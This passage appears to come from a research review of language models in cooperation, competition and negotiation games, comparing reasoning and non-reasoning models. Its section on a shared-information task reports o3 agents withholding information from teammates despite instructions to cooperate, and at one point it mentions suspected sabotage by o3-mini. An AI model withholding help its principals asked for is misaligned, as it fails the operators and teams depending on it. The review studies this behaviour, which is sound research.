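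The prompts may also have nudged the models toward the first reading. Both prompts describe the game in terms of what the player earns, and the sample record in *Corrupted by Reasoning* shows each agent its rank. An agent trying to rank high has a reason to free-ride, because a free-rider always finishes the contribution stage ahead of the contributors in its group.

This defence is weaker when the game is repeated. Suppose all seven agents give everything, but all stop giving for good once one of them free-rides. The free-rider gains 15.4 tokens once, then loses 12 in every later round because it gets 20 instead of 32. Giving everything is then the selfish choice if the chance of another round is above about 56%. Punishment works even faster. If each of the other six agents spends one token on punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, more than it gained.

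The payoffs also suggest that some reasoning models played badly even from a selfish point of view. Groups of o1-mini earned 39.8 tokens a round and groups of o3-mini at high effort earned 37.0, while agents that never gave or punished would have earned 40. Each o1 agent in a group of four gained about 185 points over ten rounds, compared with 983 for each agent in an all-GPT-4o group. But no o1 agent could have closed that gap alone, because its payoff also depended on the other three.

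### Newer models with a selfish goal

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the ambiguity by telling every agent to maximise its own points. It tested six models or settings in four games, including a three-player public goods game in which a giver gets back half of what it gives, as in Li and Shirado's game. The lead author of the earlier 15-round study also worked on *CoopEval*.

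In games played only once, the newer models nearly always refused to cooperate, whether they reasoned or not. These included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning on and off, and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a non-reasoning model from Alibaba. GPT-4o, the oldest of the group, free-rode in about 80% of public goods games, although it had cooperated in 96% of such games when Li and Shirado gave it no goal. Being given a goal may explain the change, but GPT-4o also received a chain-of-thought prompt this time, and chain-of-thought prompting alone had previously cut its cooperation to 33%.

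The researchers then changed the games so that cooperating could raise an agent's own payoff. In one version, the same partners played repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round each time. In the other, agents could sign contracts to give each other points for cooperating. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when nobody cooperates and 1 is the payoff when everyone does, the average over all models and games rose from 0.07 to 0.59 with repetition and to 0.80 with contracts. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without it in repeated games. With contracts, it scored 1.06 with reasoning and 1.14 without it. (Scores can exceed 1 because contracts move points between players.) These differences are small compared with the error margins, so the visible reasoning had no clear effect, even when the best choice required planning.

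These results suggest that the models can cooperate for selfish reasons when the rules reward cooperation. They also weaken the link between reasoning training and free-riding, because non-reasoning models now make the same choices. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by reasoning models, which would make the two kinds more alike.

### The developer and the prompt matter more

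*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games, three of them public goods games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The company that made a model explained more of this variation than the model's reasoning ability, size or generation did. This is a problem for the comparison in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, where all the reasoning models came from one company.

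Here too, turning reasoning on changed little. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, and Claude Haiku 4.5's rates with and without thinking differed by half a percentage point. Cooperation was much lower in OpenAI's small reasoning model, GPT-5 Mini (6.3%), than in its non-reasoning predecessor, GPT-4.1 Mini (38.5%). Reasoning training could be responsible, but so could any other change OpenAI made between the two models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time.

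Some reasoning models cooperated in a calculating way. The agents knew that most games would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and in more than half of all rounds up to the ninth, but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. This is close to what a shrewd selfish player would do. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, which lowers its own score but helps its partner.

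Results for the same model can also differ widely between studies. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in at least 96% of trials in Li and Shirado's two yes-or-no games, but in only 8.3% of Affonso's trials. Uncooperative partners can't be the main reason, because its cooperation rate in Affonso's games never rose above 18.5% in any round, including the first. The wording may explain the difference, since Li and Shirado described cooperation as giving or contributing points, while Affonso used neutral letters for the options and listed the payoffs. DeepSeek-V3 gave 72% of its tokens in the repeated game with rewards and punishments, but contributed in only 23% of single rounds without them.

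Cooperation also depends on how much of the past an agent sees. In one social dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B without explicit reasoning cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one earlier round and 25% of the time when it could see 80. In some games, results also varied much more from run to run without explicit reasoning than with it, so reasoning may make a model's behaviour steadier even where it does not make it more cooperative. In the public goods game of *When Agents Lie* (2026), the non-reasoning model Llama 4 Maverick earned an average payoff of 5.38, between GPT-5.2's 5.15 and Claude Opus 4.6's 5.59.

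### When helping costs nothing

Unlike these experiments, *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) gave the agents a group goal and let them help each other without losing anything. Ten agents work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them they hold 100 pieces of information, such as sales figures and department budgets. Each agent always has two tasks, each needing four particular pieces, and a public directory shows who holds what. On its turn, an agent can ask others for pieces, send pieces it has and submit finished tasks, as often as it likes. It keeps a copy of everything it sends.

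An agent earns $10,000 for each finished task it submits. The sender of a piece neither earns nor loses money. Every agent's prompt includes an instruction to maximise "the system's overall revenue" and to cooperate. An agent that follows this instruction should therefore answer every request, and even a purely selfish agent has no reason to refuse.

In the best plan, an agent asks for all its missing pieces in one round, the others send them, and it submits both tasks in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can finish about 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in a game. A program that followed this plan finished slightly more, 204, because the pieces spread as the game goes on. The table gives each model's output as a share of this ceiling, averaged over five games in which all ten agents ran the same model.

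| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The last two columns come from an experiment meant to separate unwillingness from inability. When replies are automated, a program sends every piece an agent asks for. The agent only has to ask and submit, so a low score means it can't manage its own work. When requests are automated, a program asks for every missing piece on each agent's behalf, and the agents decide whether to send them. Yadav and colleagues take a low score here as a sign that the agents are withholding information.

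On this reading, o3 and GPT-5 mini can do the task but tend not to share. They came within about 5% of the ceiling when replies were automated, but stayed below 20% when requests were automated. Gemini 2.5 Flash shared readily but asked poorly. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both conditions.

Reluctance to share does not alone explain o3-mini's results. Its agents answered 95% of requests in the normal game, and automating the requests should not have reduced output if reluctance were the only problem, but output fell from 50% to 17%. Part of the explanation is that agents still have to submit their own tasks when requests are automated. In that condition, o3-mini submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%, and o3 submitted only 43%. The condition therefore measures more than willingness to share. The program asks every holder of every missing piece in every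 round, and the models may have lost track of their own work among so many messages.

The agents' private thoughts are further evidence that o3 withheld information on purpose. Each agent had to record its thoughts every round, and the researchers searched these for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting its own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5 mini's, 3% of R1's and 0.1% of o3-mini's, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and agents could gain nothing by trading that they could not get by asking. The o3-mini games averaged only 27 finished tasks, so its agents could fail badly while almost never mentioning withholding.

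### What improved cooperation

Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first added the best plan to the prompt: ask for everything you need, send what others ask for and submit at once. The second paid the sender $1,000 for each piece it shared. The third hid public system messages, the agent's own earlier thoughts and the board showing every agent's revenue.

| Share of ceiling | Normal | Plan in prompt | Bonus for sharing | Less visible |
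|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 81% | 80% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 69% | 62% | 55% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 82% | 67% | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 77% | 67% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 37% | 33% | 32% |
| o3 | 17% | 31% | 49% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 10% | 7% | 12% |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, which fits the view that o3 needed a reason to share. But the bonus also counts as revenue, so sharing then contributes directly to the goal in the prompt. A selfish agent would respond to the bonus in the same way as one that wanted to raise the group's revenue but did not see how sharing would help.

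GPT-5 mini gained more from the plan than from the bonus, although it had been classed as unwilling to cooperate in the automated games. For this model and R1, the main obstacle may have been that "cooperate" does not specify what to do. An operator could easily add the three instructions, but even with them o3 reached less than a third of the ceiling.

Hiding information helped some models but seems to have hurt Claude Sonnet 4, though its margin of error in that condition was wide. This change removed three things at once, so it is unclear which of them mattered. The revenue board could plausibly have caused rivalry, since it ranks agents that are supposed to work together.

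### Which models were reasoning

The best model in the study, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a reasoning model, and the clearest non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1 mini, came last, so the low scores of o3 and GPT-5 mini add little to the evidence that reasoning makes models less cooperative. R1, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini are reasoning models too. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash can run either way, and Yadav and colleagues do not report which setting they used. Claude, which came second, may well have run without extended reasoning, because Li and Shirado had to switch that on for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

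The answer format also put GPT-4.1 mini at a disadvantage, because the prompt's examples list an agent's actions before its private thoughts. Non-reasoning models faced the same disadvantage in one of the beer-game studies and with one of the Hanabi prompts. This ordering may explain some of GPT-4.1 mini's failures, such as submitting only 11% of the tasks it could have finished.

R1's place in the middle is uncertain. It reached 76% of the ceiling in games of 10 rounds, 46% in games of 20 and 68% in games of 30, and there is no obvious reason why it should do worst at the middle length. Its average for 20 rounds is 94 tasks in the main results but 84, with an error margin of 31, in an appendix. With 20 agents instead of 10, R1 finished about a fifth of the possible tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro finished nearly three quarters.

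o3 and GPT-4.1 mini were more consistent. Over 10, 20 and 30 rounds, o3 reached between 15% and 25% of the ceiling, and GPT-4.1 mini never exceeded 10%. In the standard game, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished nearly five times as many tasks as o3. These two reasoning models had the same instructions, but the gap between them is about as wide as the one Li and Shirado found between GPT-4o and o1 in their public goods game.

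## Playing against opponents that adapt, with and without a clock

In a contest, one player's gain is usually another's loss, and the best move depends on what the opponent will do, which the player has to predict. The opponent is predicting too, so a player may need to consider what the opponent expects, then what the opponent thinks the player expects, and so on, with no obvious place to stop.

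### Counting the steps of a forecast

Economists study such chains with a small game. Two players each request a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who requests exactly one point less than the other also gets a bonus of 20 points.

*The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Kader and Lee, 2024) uses this game to measure strategic depth. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and requests 20, the largest guaranteed amount. A level-1 player expects the opponent to request 20 and requests 19, a level-2 player expects 19 and requests 18, and so on. The table shows what a player earns.

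| Player's request | Opponent requests 20 | Opponent requests 19 | Opponent requests 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (level 0) | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 19 (level 1) | 39 | 19 | 19 |
| 18 (level 2) | 18 | 38 | 18 |
| 17 (level 3) | 17 | 17 | 37 |

An extra step of reasoning helps a player only against an opponent exactly one level lower. A level-3 player that meets a level-0 opponent earns 17, less than if it had ignored the opponent. No pair of fixed requests is stable, because one player could always gain by changing. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, requesting 20, 19, 18 and 17 with probabilities of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and 16 and 15 with 25% each. They then earn 20 points on average, the same as a player who always requests 20.

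Kader and Lee compared three reasoning models with three older models without reasoning training, collecting 100 answers per model. In the request game, most of the models played at a shallow level. People in an earlier experiment had mainly requested 18 or 17, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was the only model that played at that depth. The other two reasoning models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 4, often requested 20 or a number that fitted no level.

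Reasoning models did better in the beauty contest, where 11 players each pick a number from 0 to 100 and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Level-0 players pick 50 on average. Each level above that takes one more step of reasoning, so level 1 picks 33, level 2 picks 22, and further steps approach 0. o1 averaged 4.4 steps and GPT-4 averaged 2.4. With a multiplier of four thirds, where the steps lead up to 100, o1's average fell to 1.0 and the other five models' averages fell to zero. Kader and Lee suspect that the models had mostly seen versions that lead downward. Memory may therefore explain some of the apparent depth, but it can't explain all of it, because o1 also averaged 2.8 steps in a less widely studied guessing game, compared with 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.8 for people.

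### Twenty-two models, one move each

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Strategic Reasoning*, tested 22 models in 13 one-off games at greater scale. They ran each game 30 times per model and fitted a formula to the choices. It assumes that a player of level $k$ picks action $a$ with probability

$$p^{(k)}(a) = \frac{\exp\left(\gamma k\, U^{(k)}(a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\gamma k\, U^{(k)}(b)\right)}$$

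where $U^{(k)}(a)$ is the expected payoff of $a$ against a mixture of lower-level opponents, and $\gamma$ is how firmly the player follows the payoffs. At $k = 0$ every action is equally likely. Levels vary around a mean $\tau$, which serves as the measure of depth. The table averages $\tau$ over the versions of each type of game.

| Type of game (number of versions) | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
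|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive (3) | 1.4 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cooperation (3) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.4 | 3.9 |
| Mixed motives (3) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Moving first (1) | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Uncertain payoffs (2) | 2.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Signalling (1) | 3.6 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

Counting ties, o3-mini had the highest score in seven games, o1 in six and R1 in five. In competitive games, though, o1 was the only one of the three with a clear lead over the non-reasoning models. R1 scored close to zero in two of the three versions.

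A model can get a high $\tau$ without forecasting its opponent's moves well. Jia and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that o1 nearly always chose the option whose worst outcome was least bad. This rule, called maximin, works well in competitive games but doesn't require predicting what the particular opponent will do. R1 did try to predict its opponent, usually by assuming that the opponent would pursue its own payoff, but it scored low in the competitive games.

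The cooperation scores are also easy to misread. In the version that Jia and colleagues print, two players get 8 each if both take a risk on the other, and 5 each if both play safe. If only one takes the risk, that player gets 0 and the other gets 7. Against an opponent who chooses at random, playing safe earns 6 on average and taking the risk earns 4, so the formula predicts that every level above 0 will favour the safe option. R1's high score there is therefore not evidence of the skill at achieving mutual benefit that Jia and colleagues credit it with. Four models also score exactly 4.225 in one of the games with uncertain payoffs. That is probably the value the method returns when a model makes the same choice in all 30 trials, rather than a count of four steps.

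Longer reasoning was not associated with better choices in the three games where Jia and colleagues compared its length. Both o1 and R1 scored highest in the game where they wrote least, which was the competitive game for o1 and the cooperation game for R1. R1's reasoning in the competitive game was repetitive and often expressed self-doubt. But a model may write more because a game is harder for it, so these results don't show that R1 would have chosen better if it had reasoned less.

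Prompting non-reasoning models for a chain of thought had unpredictable effects. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), reports that this raised V3's depth from 0.2 to 3.3 in one cooperation game but cut it from 3.4 to 0.1 in the signalling game. In one competitive game, it raised Claude 3 Opus's depth from 1.1 to 4.3 and cut GPT-4o's from 1.5 to 0.5.

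### From one move to many

A player in a one-off game can't learn from earlier rounds or correct a bad forecast, so Kader and Lee also ran the beauty contest over ten rounds. Each model played in a group of its own copies and saw the results of every earlier round. The reasoning models generally reached the equilibrium faster, but by the tenth round every model except Gemini 1.5 Flash was close to it. This happened even with the multiplier of four thirds, where all the models had started near level 0. Depth in a single round therefore predicts a model's opening moves better than its later ones, at least when everyone in the group is learning in the same way.

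Some models hardly adjust at all. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, studied Qwen 2.5 models, which have no reasoning training, in a ten-round public goods game. People's contributions fell over the rounds, while the models' stayed level or rose. The models gave less in games with a known end than in games that might continue indefinitely, but they did not cut their contributions in a round that the prompt announced as the last. Teo concludes that they recall a way of playing for each type of game instead of working one out as they play. At least one reasoning model, Gemini 3 Pro, did better in this respect and never cooperated in the final round of Affonso's games.

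### Three hundred rounds of rock-paper-scissors

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) tested learning over a much longer game. They had four models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programmed opponents, and compared the models with 411 people who had faced the same programs. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1.

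Against an unpredictable opponent, a player can expect at most 0.67 points a round, but these programs were predictable. Some followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats the other player's previous move. A player who spots the pattern can earn 2.6 to 2.7 points a round. Other programs adapted by looking for patterns in the player's moves and countering the move they predicted.

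Against the fixed patterns, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. The open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B got worse as the game went on, and Wang and colleagues suggest that it could not use such a long record of the game. No person or model beat the most complex pattern more often than chance.

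To find out how the players chose their moves, the researchers used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The score depended on how well the program predicted a player's moves and how simple it was. The best simple programs for people and for GPT-OSS-120B only counted how often the opponent had played each move. Those for the two Gemini models also took account of what had just happened, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. Counting alone doesn't help against an opponent that plays rock, paper and scissors in strict rotation, because each move appears a third of the time, but a player who looks at the previous move can predict the next one.

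None of these programs allowed for the opponent modelling the player in return, so all the players were at level 1 in the terms used earlier. This fits their lower win rates against the adaptive programs. The more successful models had a better record of the opponent's habits, but they didn't reason through more levels of what each player thinks the other is thinking. All four models can reason, so the experiment doesn't show how much of their success came from reasoning.

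### When the game does not wait

None of these games limited how long a model could take over a move. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scaling*, introduced STAR, a war game that runs with or without a clock. Two models command identical armies of infantry, cavalry and archers on a board of hexagons, see only part of the enemy's forces, and win by eliminating the enemy. In the turn-based mode, a model has unlimited time to deliberate, but in the real-time mode, the battle continues while it reasons.

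Some of the models come in versions with and without reasoning:

| Share of games won | Untimed, reasoning | Untimed, non-reasoning | Real time, reasoning | Real time, non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 100% | 14% | 21% | 34% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 23% | 42% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 8% | 45% | not tested |

Without a clock, the reasoning version did better in all three pairs. With a clock, it did worse in both pairs tested. Comparisons across a row need care because the two modes had different sets of opponents. Many of the untimed win rates are multiples of one thirteenth, so they appear to come from only about a dozen decided games per model. Kimi-K2's gap is large enough to be convincing with so few games, but neither Qwen gap would be convincing on its own.

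The number of moves probably explains the reversal. In a separate comparison, Qwen3-30B's reasoning version averaged 95 actions per game and the non-reasoning version 492. The reasoning version's commands failed less often (19% compared with 31%), but even if the action counts include failed commands, it made only about 77 valid moves per game, compared with about 340 for the non-reasoning version.

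DeepSeek-Chat, normally DeepSeek's non-reasoning option, came third of 14 in the untimed games, so reasoning training was not necessary to do well. GLM-4.6 did well in both the untimed and real-time games, which Li, Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the fast hardware and software that ran it. The real-time results therefore depend on how fast a model is served as well as how long it reasons.

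Slowness does not explain every defeat. *PillagerBench* (Schipper, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of two agents against programmed opponents in two-minute Minecraft games. Teams using o3-mini won 36% of their games, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46% for GPT-4o. The gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o is under two standard errors, so it could be chance. o3-mini took 25 seconds to reply on average, but the agents wrote their first instructions before the clock started and often needed no others. By the researchers' formula, o3-mini was therefore idle for only about 9 of the 120 seconds, which can hardly explain why it scored 39% fewer points than GPT-4o. It did take more points away from the other team than either of the other models did, and Schipper and colleagues think it concentrated on sabotage at the expense of its own score.

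### Counting tokens instead of seconds

Advancing the game one step each time the model has written a set number of tokens removes the effect of hardware. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1 this way in three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and preparing meals alongside a scripted partner. If the model has no move ready, the game uses a default, such as carrying straight on.

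R1 averaged 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1 when it could write 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when it could write 4,000, because the game had changed before it finished reasoning. In one snake game, R1 correctly worked out that the nearest food was a trap, but by then the snake had already moved. V3 answered in time, went for the food and crashed three steps later. V3's scores barely changed with the time limit, but they fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

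Stopping R1's reasoning at the limit did not help. R1 scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for V3, because an interrupted chain of thought usually produced no move. The two models did better together, with R1 reasoning continuously while V3 read its unfinished notes and chose each move. They averaged 0.58 even under the greatest time pressure. Wen and colleagues average over all three games, so the scores don't show how much having a partner in the game mattered.

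More recent models face the same trade-off. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 50 games and web tasks, most of them for a single agent, such as winning a live auction. It compared low and high reasoning effort for six of the models under three clocks: one that stopped while the model reasoned, one that ran in real time, and one that advanced one second for every 64 tokens.

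With the clock stopped, higher effort improved all six models' results. With the token clock or in real time, it helped in some cases and hurt in others. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of tasks with the clock stopped, 30% with the token clock and 14% in real time. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 34% and 24%. GPT-6 Astra at high effort was the most reliable of the 12 combinations of model and effort level in real time, completing 36% of the tasks in all three attempts. People did much better where quick reactions mattered, completing 72% of the games compared with 32% for the best model. On the web tasks, which had detailed rules to read, GPT-6 Astra completed 52% and people completed 7%.

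Reasoning models may be slow partly because training like R1's rewards right answers regardless of how long they take. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) compares models trained with and without a clock. On tasks unlike those in training, two methods that trained models to reason under time pressure averaged 83% and 61% of the available reward. A standard reasoning model and a system that combines planning with quick reactions, as the R1 and V3 pair did, each averaged 18%. Even under extreme time pressure, the models trained with a clock did at least as well as a model that did not reason.

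### Household robots

Extra reasoning can also take more time in cooperative work. In *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models*, Li, Hamilton and colleagues (2025) had pairs of simulated robots carry out household tasks, such as finding a mat and moving it to another room. Either one model directed both robots, or each robot had its own model and had to work out what the other was doing. In half of the tests the models had information on where everything was, and in the other half the robots had to search.

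| Planning and information | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o3-mini | Steps, GPT-4o | Steps, o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One planner, everything visible | 82% | 89% | 1,144 | 2,347 |
| One planner, objects hidden | 85% | 86% | 2,036 | 2,815 |
| Two planners, everything visible | 88% | 89% | 1,831 | 1,952 |
| Two planners, objects hidden | 86% | 92% | 5,375 | 4,977 |

The reasoning model, o3-mini, completed a higher percentage of tasks in every arrangement, but by only one percentage point in two of them. It used more simulation steps in three of the four, which Li, Hamilton and colleagues attribute to the time it took over each decision. It used fewer steps in the hardest arrangement, with two planners and hidden objects, which is the one closest to the beer game. The evidence is thin, because each model ran for ten hours, so the slower one finished fewer tasks, and the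 number of steps varied greatly from task to task.

The researchers also tested a version of Llama 70B trained to reason by imitating R1's answers, a method called distillation. With one planner, it completed 70% to 72% of tasks, compared with 84% for the ordinary Llama 3.0 70B. With two planners, the two models did equally well. The earlier version of the 22-model study has similarly mixed results for the smaller Llama 8B. The distilled model showed less strategic depth than the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B in all three competitive games (0.2 to 0.3, compared with 1.0 to 1.5), but more in the games with uncertain payoffs.

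## Negotiating, and standing in for human negotiators

Negotiators gain from reaching a deal but compete over its terms, and each usually knows only their own preferences. Some researchers want language models to negotiate as well as possible. Others use them to simulate how a group of people, such as managers or regulators, would behave. For that purpose, the best move may be the wrong output, because real people might not make it.

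### Reasoning on and off

Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Thought*, had models play three negotiation games with copies of themselves in English, German and Italian. In Deal or No Deal, two players divide objects that they value differently. Suppose the objects are a book, two hats and two balls. Player A values each ball at 4 points, each hat at 1 and the book at nothing, while player B values the book at 6 and everything else at 1. If A takes both balls and a hat and B takes the rest, A scores 9 and B scores 7. The players have five turns to talk and submit secret claims, and both score zero if the claims conflict. In Clean Up, each player sees only its own grid of objects, and the two must make their grids match. In Air Balloon Survival, they agree on which items to keep on a sinking balloon without knowing how much the other player values each one.

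A model's score out of 100 combines the share of games it finished within the rules and the quality of the outcomes in those games.

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.1 | 92.5 | +31.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.4 | 90.5 | +29.1 |
| Claude 4 | 62.6 | 86.6 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-3 80B (separate versions) | 19.0 | 75.0 | +56.0 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 10.8 | 15.2 | +4.4 |
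| Llama 3.3 70B, then a version distilled from R1 | 35.7 | 15.1 | −20.6 |

With reasoning on, GPT-5's score rose by about half, and its games cost nearly four times as much. The 31.4% gain given in the paper's abstract is the difference in points. GPT-5's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so its "off" games probably used the lowest effort level. The distilled Llama did worse than the ordinary one, as a similar model did when one planner directed both household robots. In the German games, the distilled Llama's reasoning sometimes mixed as many as eight languages.

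Part of the gain may come from following the rules rather than from better bargaining. Deal or No Deal gives a player no second chance after a reply in the wrong format. In the English balloon game, Qwen-3 scored exactly 0 without reasoning and 88.7 with it. The score of 0 looks more like a failure to complete the game than poor bargaining. Models that already played well without reasoning had little to gain from it. Claude 4, for example, scored 90.1 without reasoning and 94.4 with it in the English version of Deal or No Deal.

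Each model negotiated with a copy of itself, and the quality measures mostly reward deals that are good for the pair. A high score therefore shows that a model can find an efficient deal, but not that it would outnegotiate a different model.

### What more effort buys

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how the gains were divided as well as how large they were. A buyer and a seller bargain over a quantity $q$ and a payment $T$. The buyer knows whether customer demand is high or low, while the seller knows only that both are equally likely. If they agree in round $\tau$, their payoffs are

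$$U_B = \delta_B^{\tau-1}\,(R(q) - T), \qquad U_S = \delta_S^{\tau-1}\,(T - cq)$$

where $R(q)$ is the buyer's expected revenue, $c$ is the cost of making one unit, and the factors $\delta_B$ and $\delta_S$ make delay expensive. With a factor of 0.9, a deal in round three is worth 81% of the same deal in round one.

Liang and Xu ran GPT-5.2 against itself 240 times at each of three effort levels:

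| Reasoning effort | Rounds to a deal | Share of possible gains, before delay | Share of possible gains, after delay | Buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.95 | 97.2% | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Medium | 2.68 | 98.2% | 76.9% | 37.9% |
| High | 2.53 | 97.7% | 78.5% | 36.5% |

All 720 negotiations ended in a deal. More effort led to faster deals, with most of the speedup between low and medium effort. The deals were no more efficient, and the change in the buyer's share could be due to chance.

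In the same study, when the product's retail price was twice as high, the weaker GPT-4o mini made an average profit of $2,782 as the buyer, compared with $2,059 for GPT-5.2. Liang and Xu infer that a more capable buyer does not necessarily earn more. But the GPT-4o mini buyer faced a GPT-4o mini seller, so it may have done well only because the seller was weak.

Reasoning models can also understand what a partner wants without profiting from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-235B agents negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery and warranty, and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Some agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Their reasoning showed that they understood the list early and accurately, but when only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse.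 Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for enough in return. A template that required agents to name a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient. Cosentino and colleagues tested only reasoning models, so reasoning may still have helped somewhat.

How often an agent reaches a deal is, alone, a poor measure of its negotiating skill. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), agents that reached a deal at least 97% of the time had scores from 0.52 to 0.69 for the surplus they obtained.

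### Solvers and samplers

*When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (Andric, 2026) distinguishes between a solver, which finds the best action, and a sampler, which reproduces the range of things people might plausibly do, including mistakes and late concessions. In the beer game, a solver counts all the beer already on its way, while a sampler that imitated Sterman's players well would count only about a third of it.

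A model can be right about the most common human answer and still be a bad sampler. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, asked models to predict how groups of people had answered multiple-choice questions. If $P$ is the distribution of the people's answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ gives every option the same probability, the basic score is

$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

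Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. Suppose 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B. The even guess, 50% each, has a TVD of 0.2. A model that puts all its probability on A has a TVD of 0.3 and scores −50, worse than the even guess.

Reasoning did not improve these predictions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without it and 39.5 with it, and GPT-4.1 and R1 both scored 34.5.

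Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, used records of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. Pretrained base models predicted the participants' responses better than models with further training. Predictions were worse by an average of 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models and 0.11 for instruction-tuned ones, so most of the decline seems to occur without any reasoning training. Hu and colleagues found that large instruction-tuned models predicted better than their pretrained bases. However, they measured the two differently, letting the instruction-tuned models state percentages but reading the base models' predictions from token probabilities.

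In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026), extended reasoning did make models combine evidence in a more human-like way. The player in this experiment presses four buttons that light up red or green, then has to say which one is biased towards red. People did nearly as well as the best possible strategy, succeeding about 61% of the time compared with 68%, so a model that got better at the task would also become more like them. Where people depart from the best strategy, playing well conflicts with resembling them. In behavioural games, Teo found that models beyond a certain size reason towards the equilibrium and away from what people do.

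### Five parties and a deadline

Andric tested whether simulated negotiations end the way human ones might, which a single answer can't show. Each negotiation has five agents with their own goals and red lines. In two of the three scenarios, they discuss limits on financial trading, with the opponents divided in one and united in the other. The third concerns emergency cuts in electricity supply. A negotiation lasts at most 15 turns, or three per party. Every prompt includes a warning that one of the five parties, a regulatory authority, will then decide any unresolved issues based on the positions taken.

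On its turn, an agent supports, opposes, concedes, makes a counterproposal or leaves, and gives a reason. A program uses the last ten turns to label the outcome. A compromise requires at least 30% of those turns to be concessions, and these must come from at least two parties. A consensus requires 80% to be support or concessions, including every turn in the final round. Otherwise, the authority normally decides.

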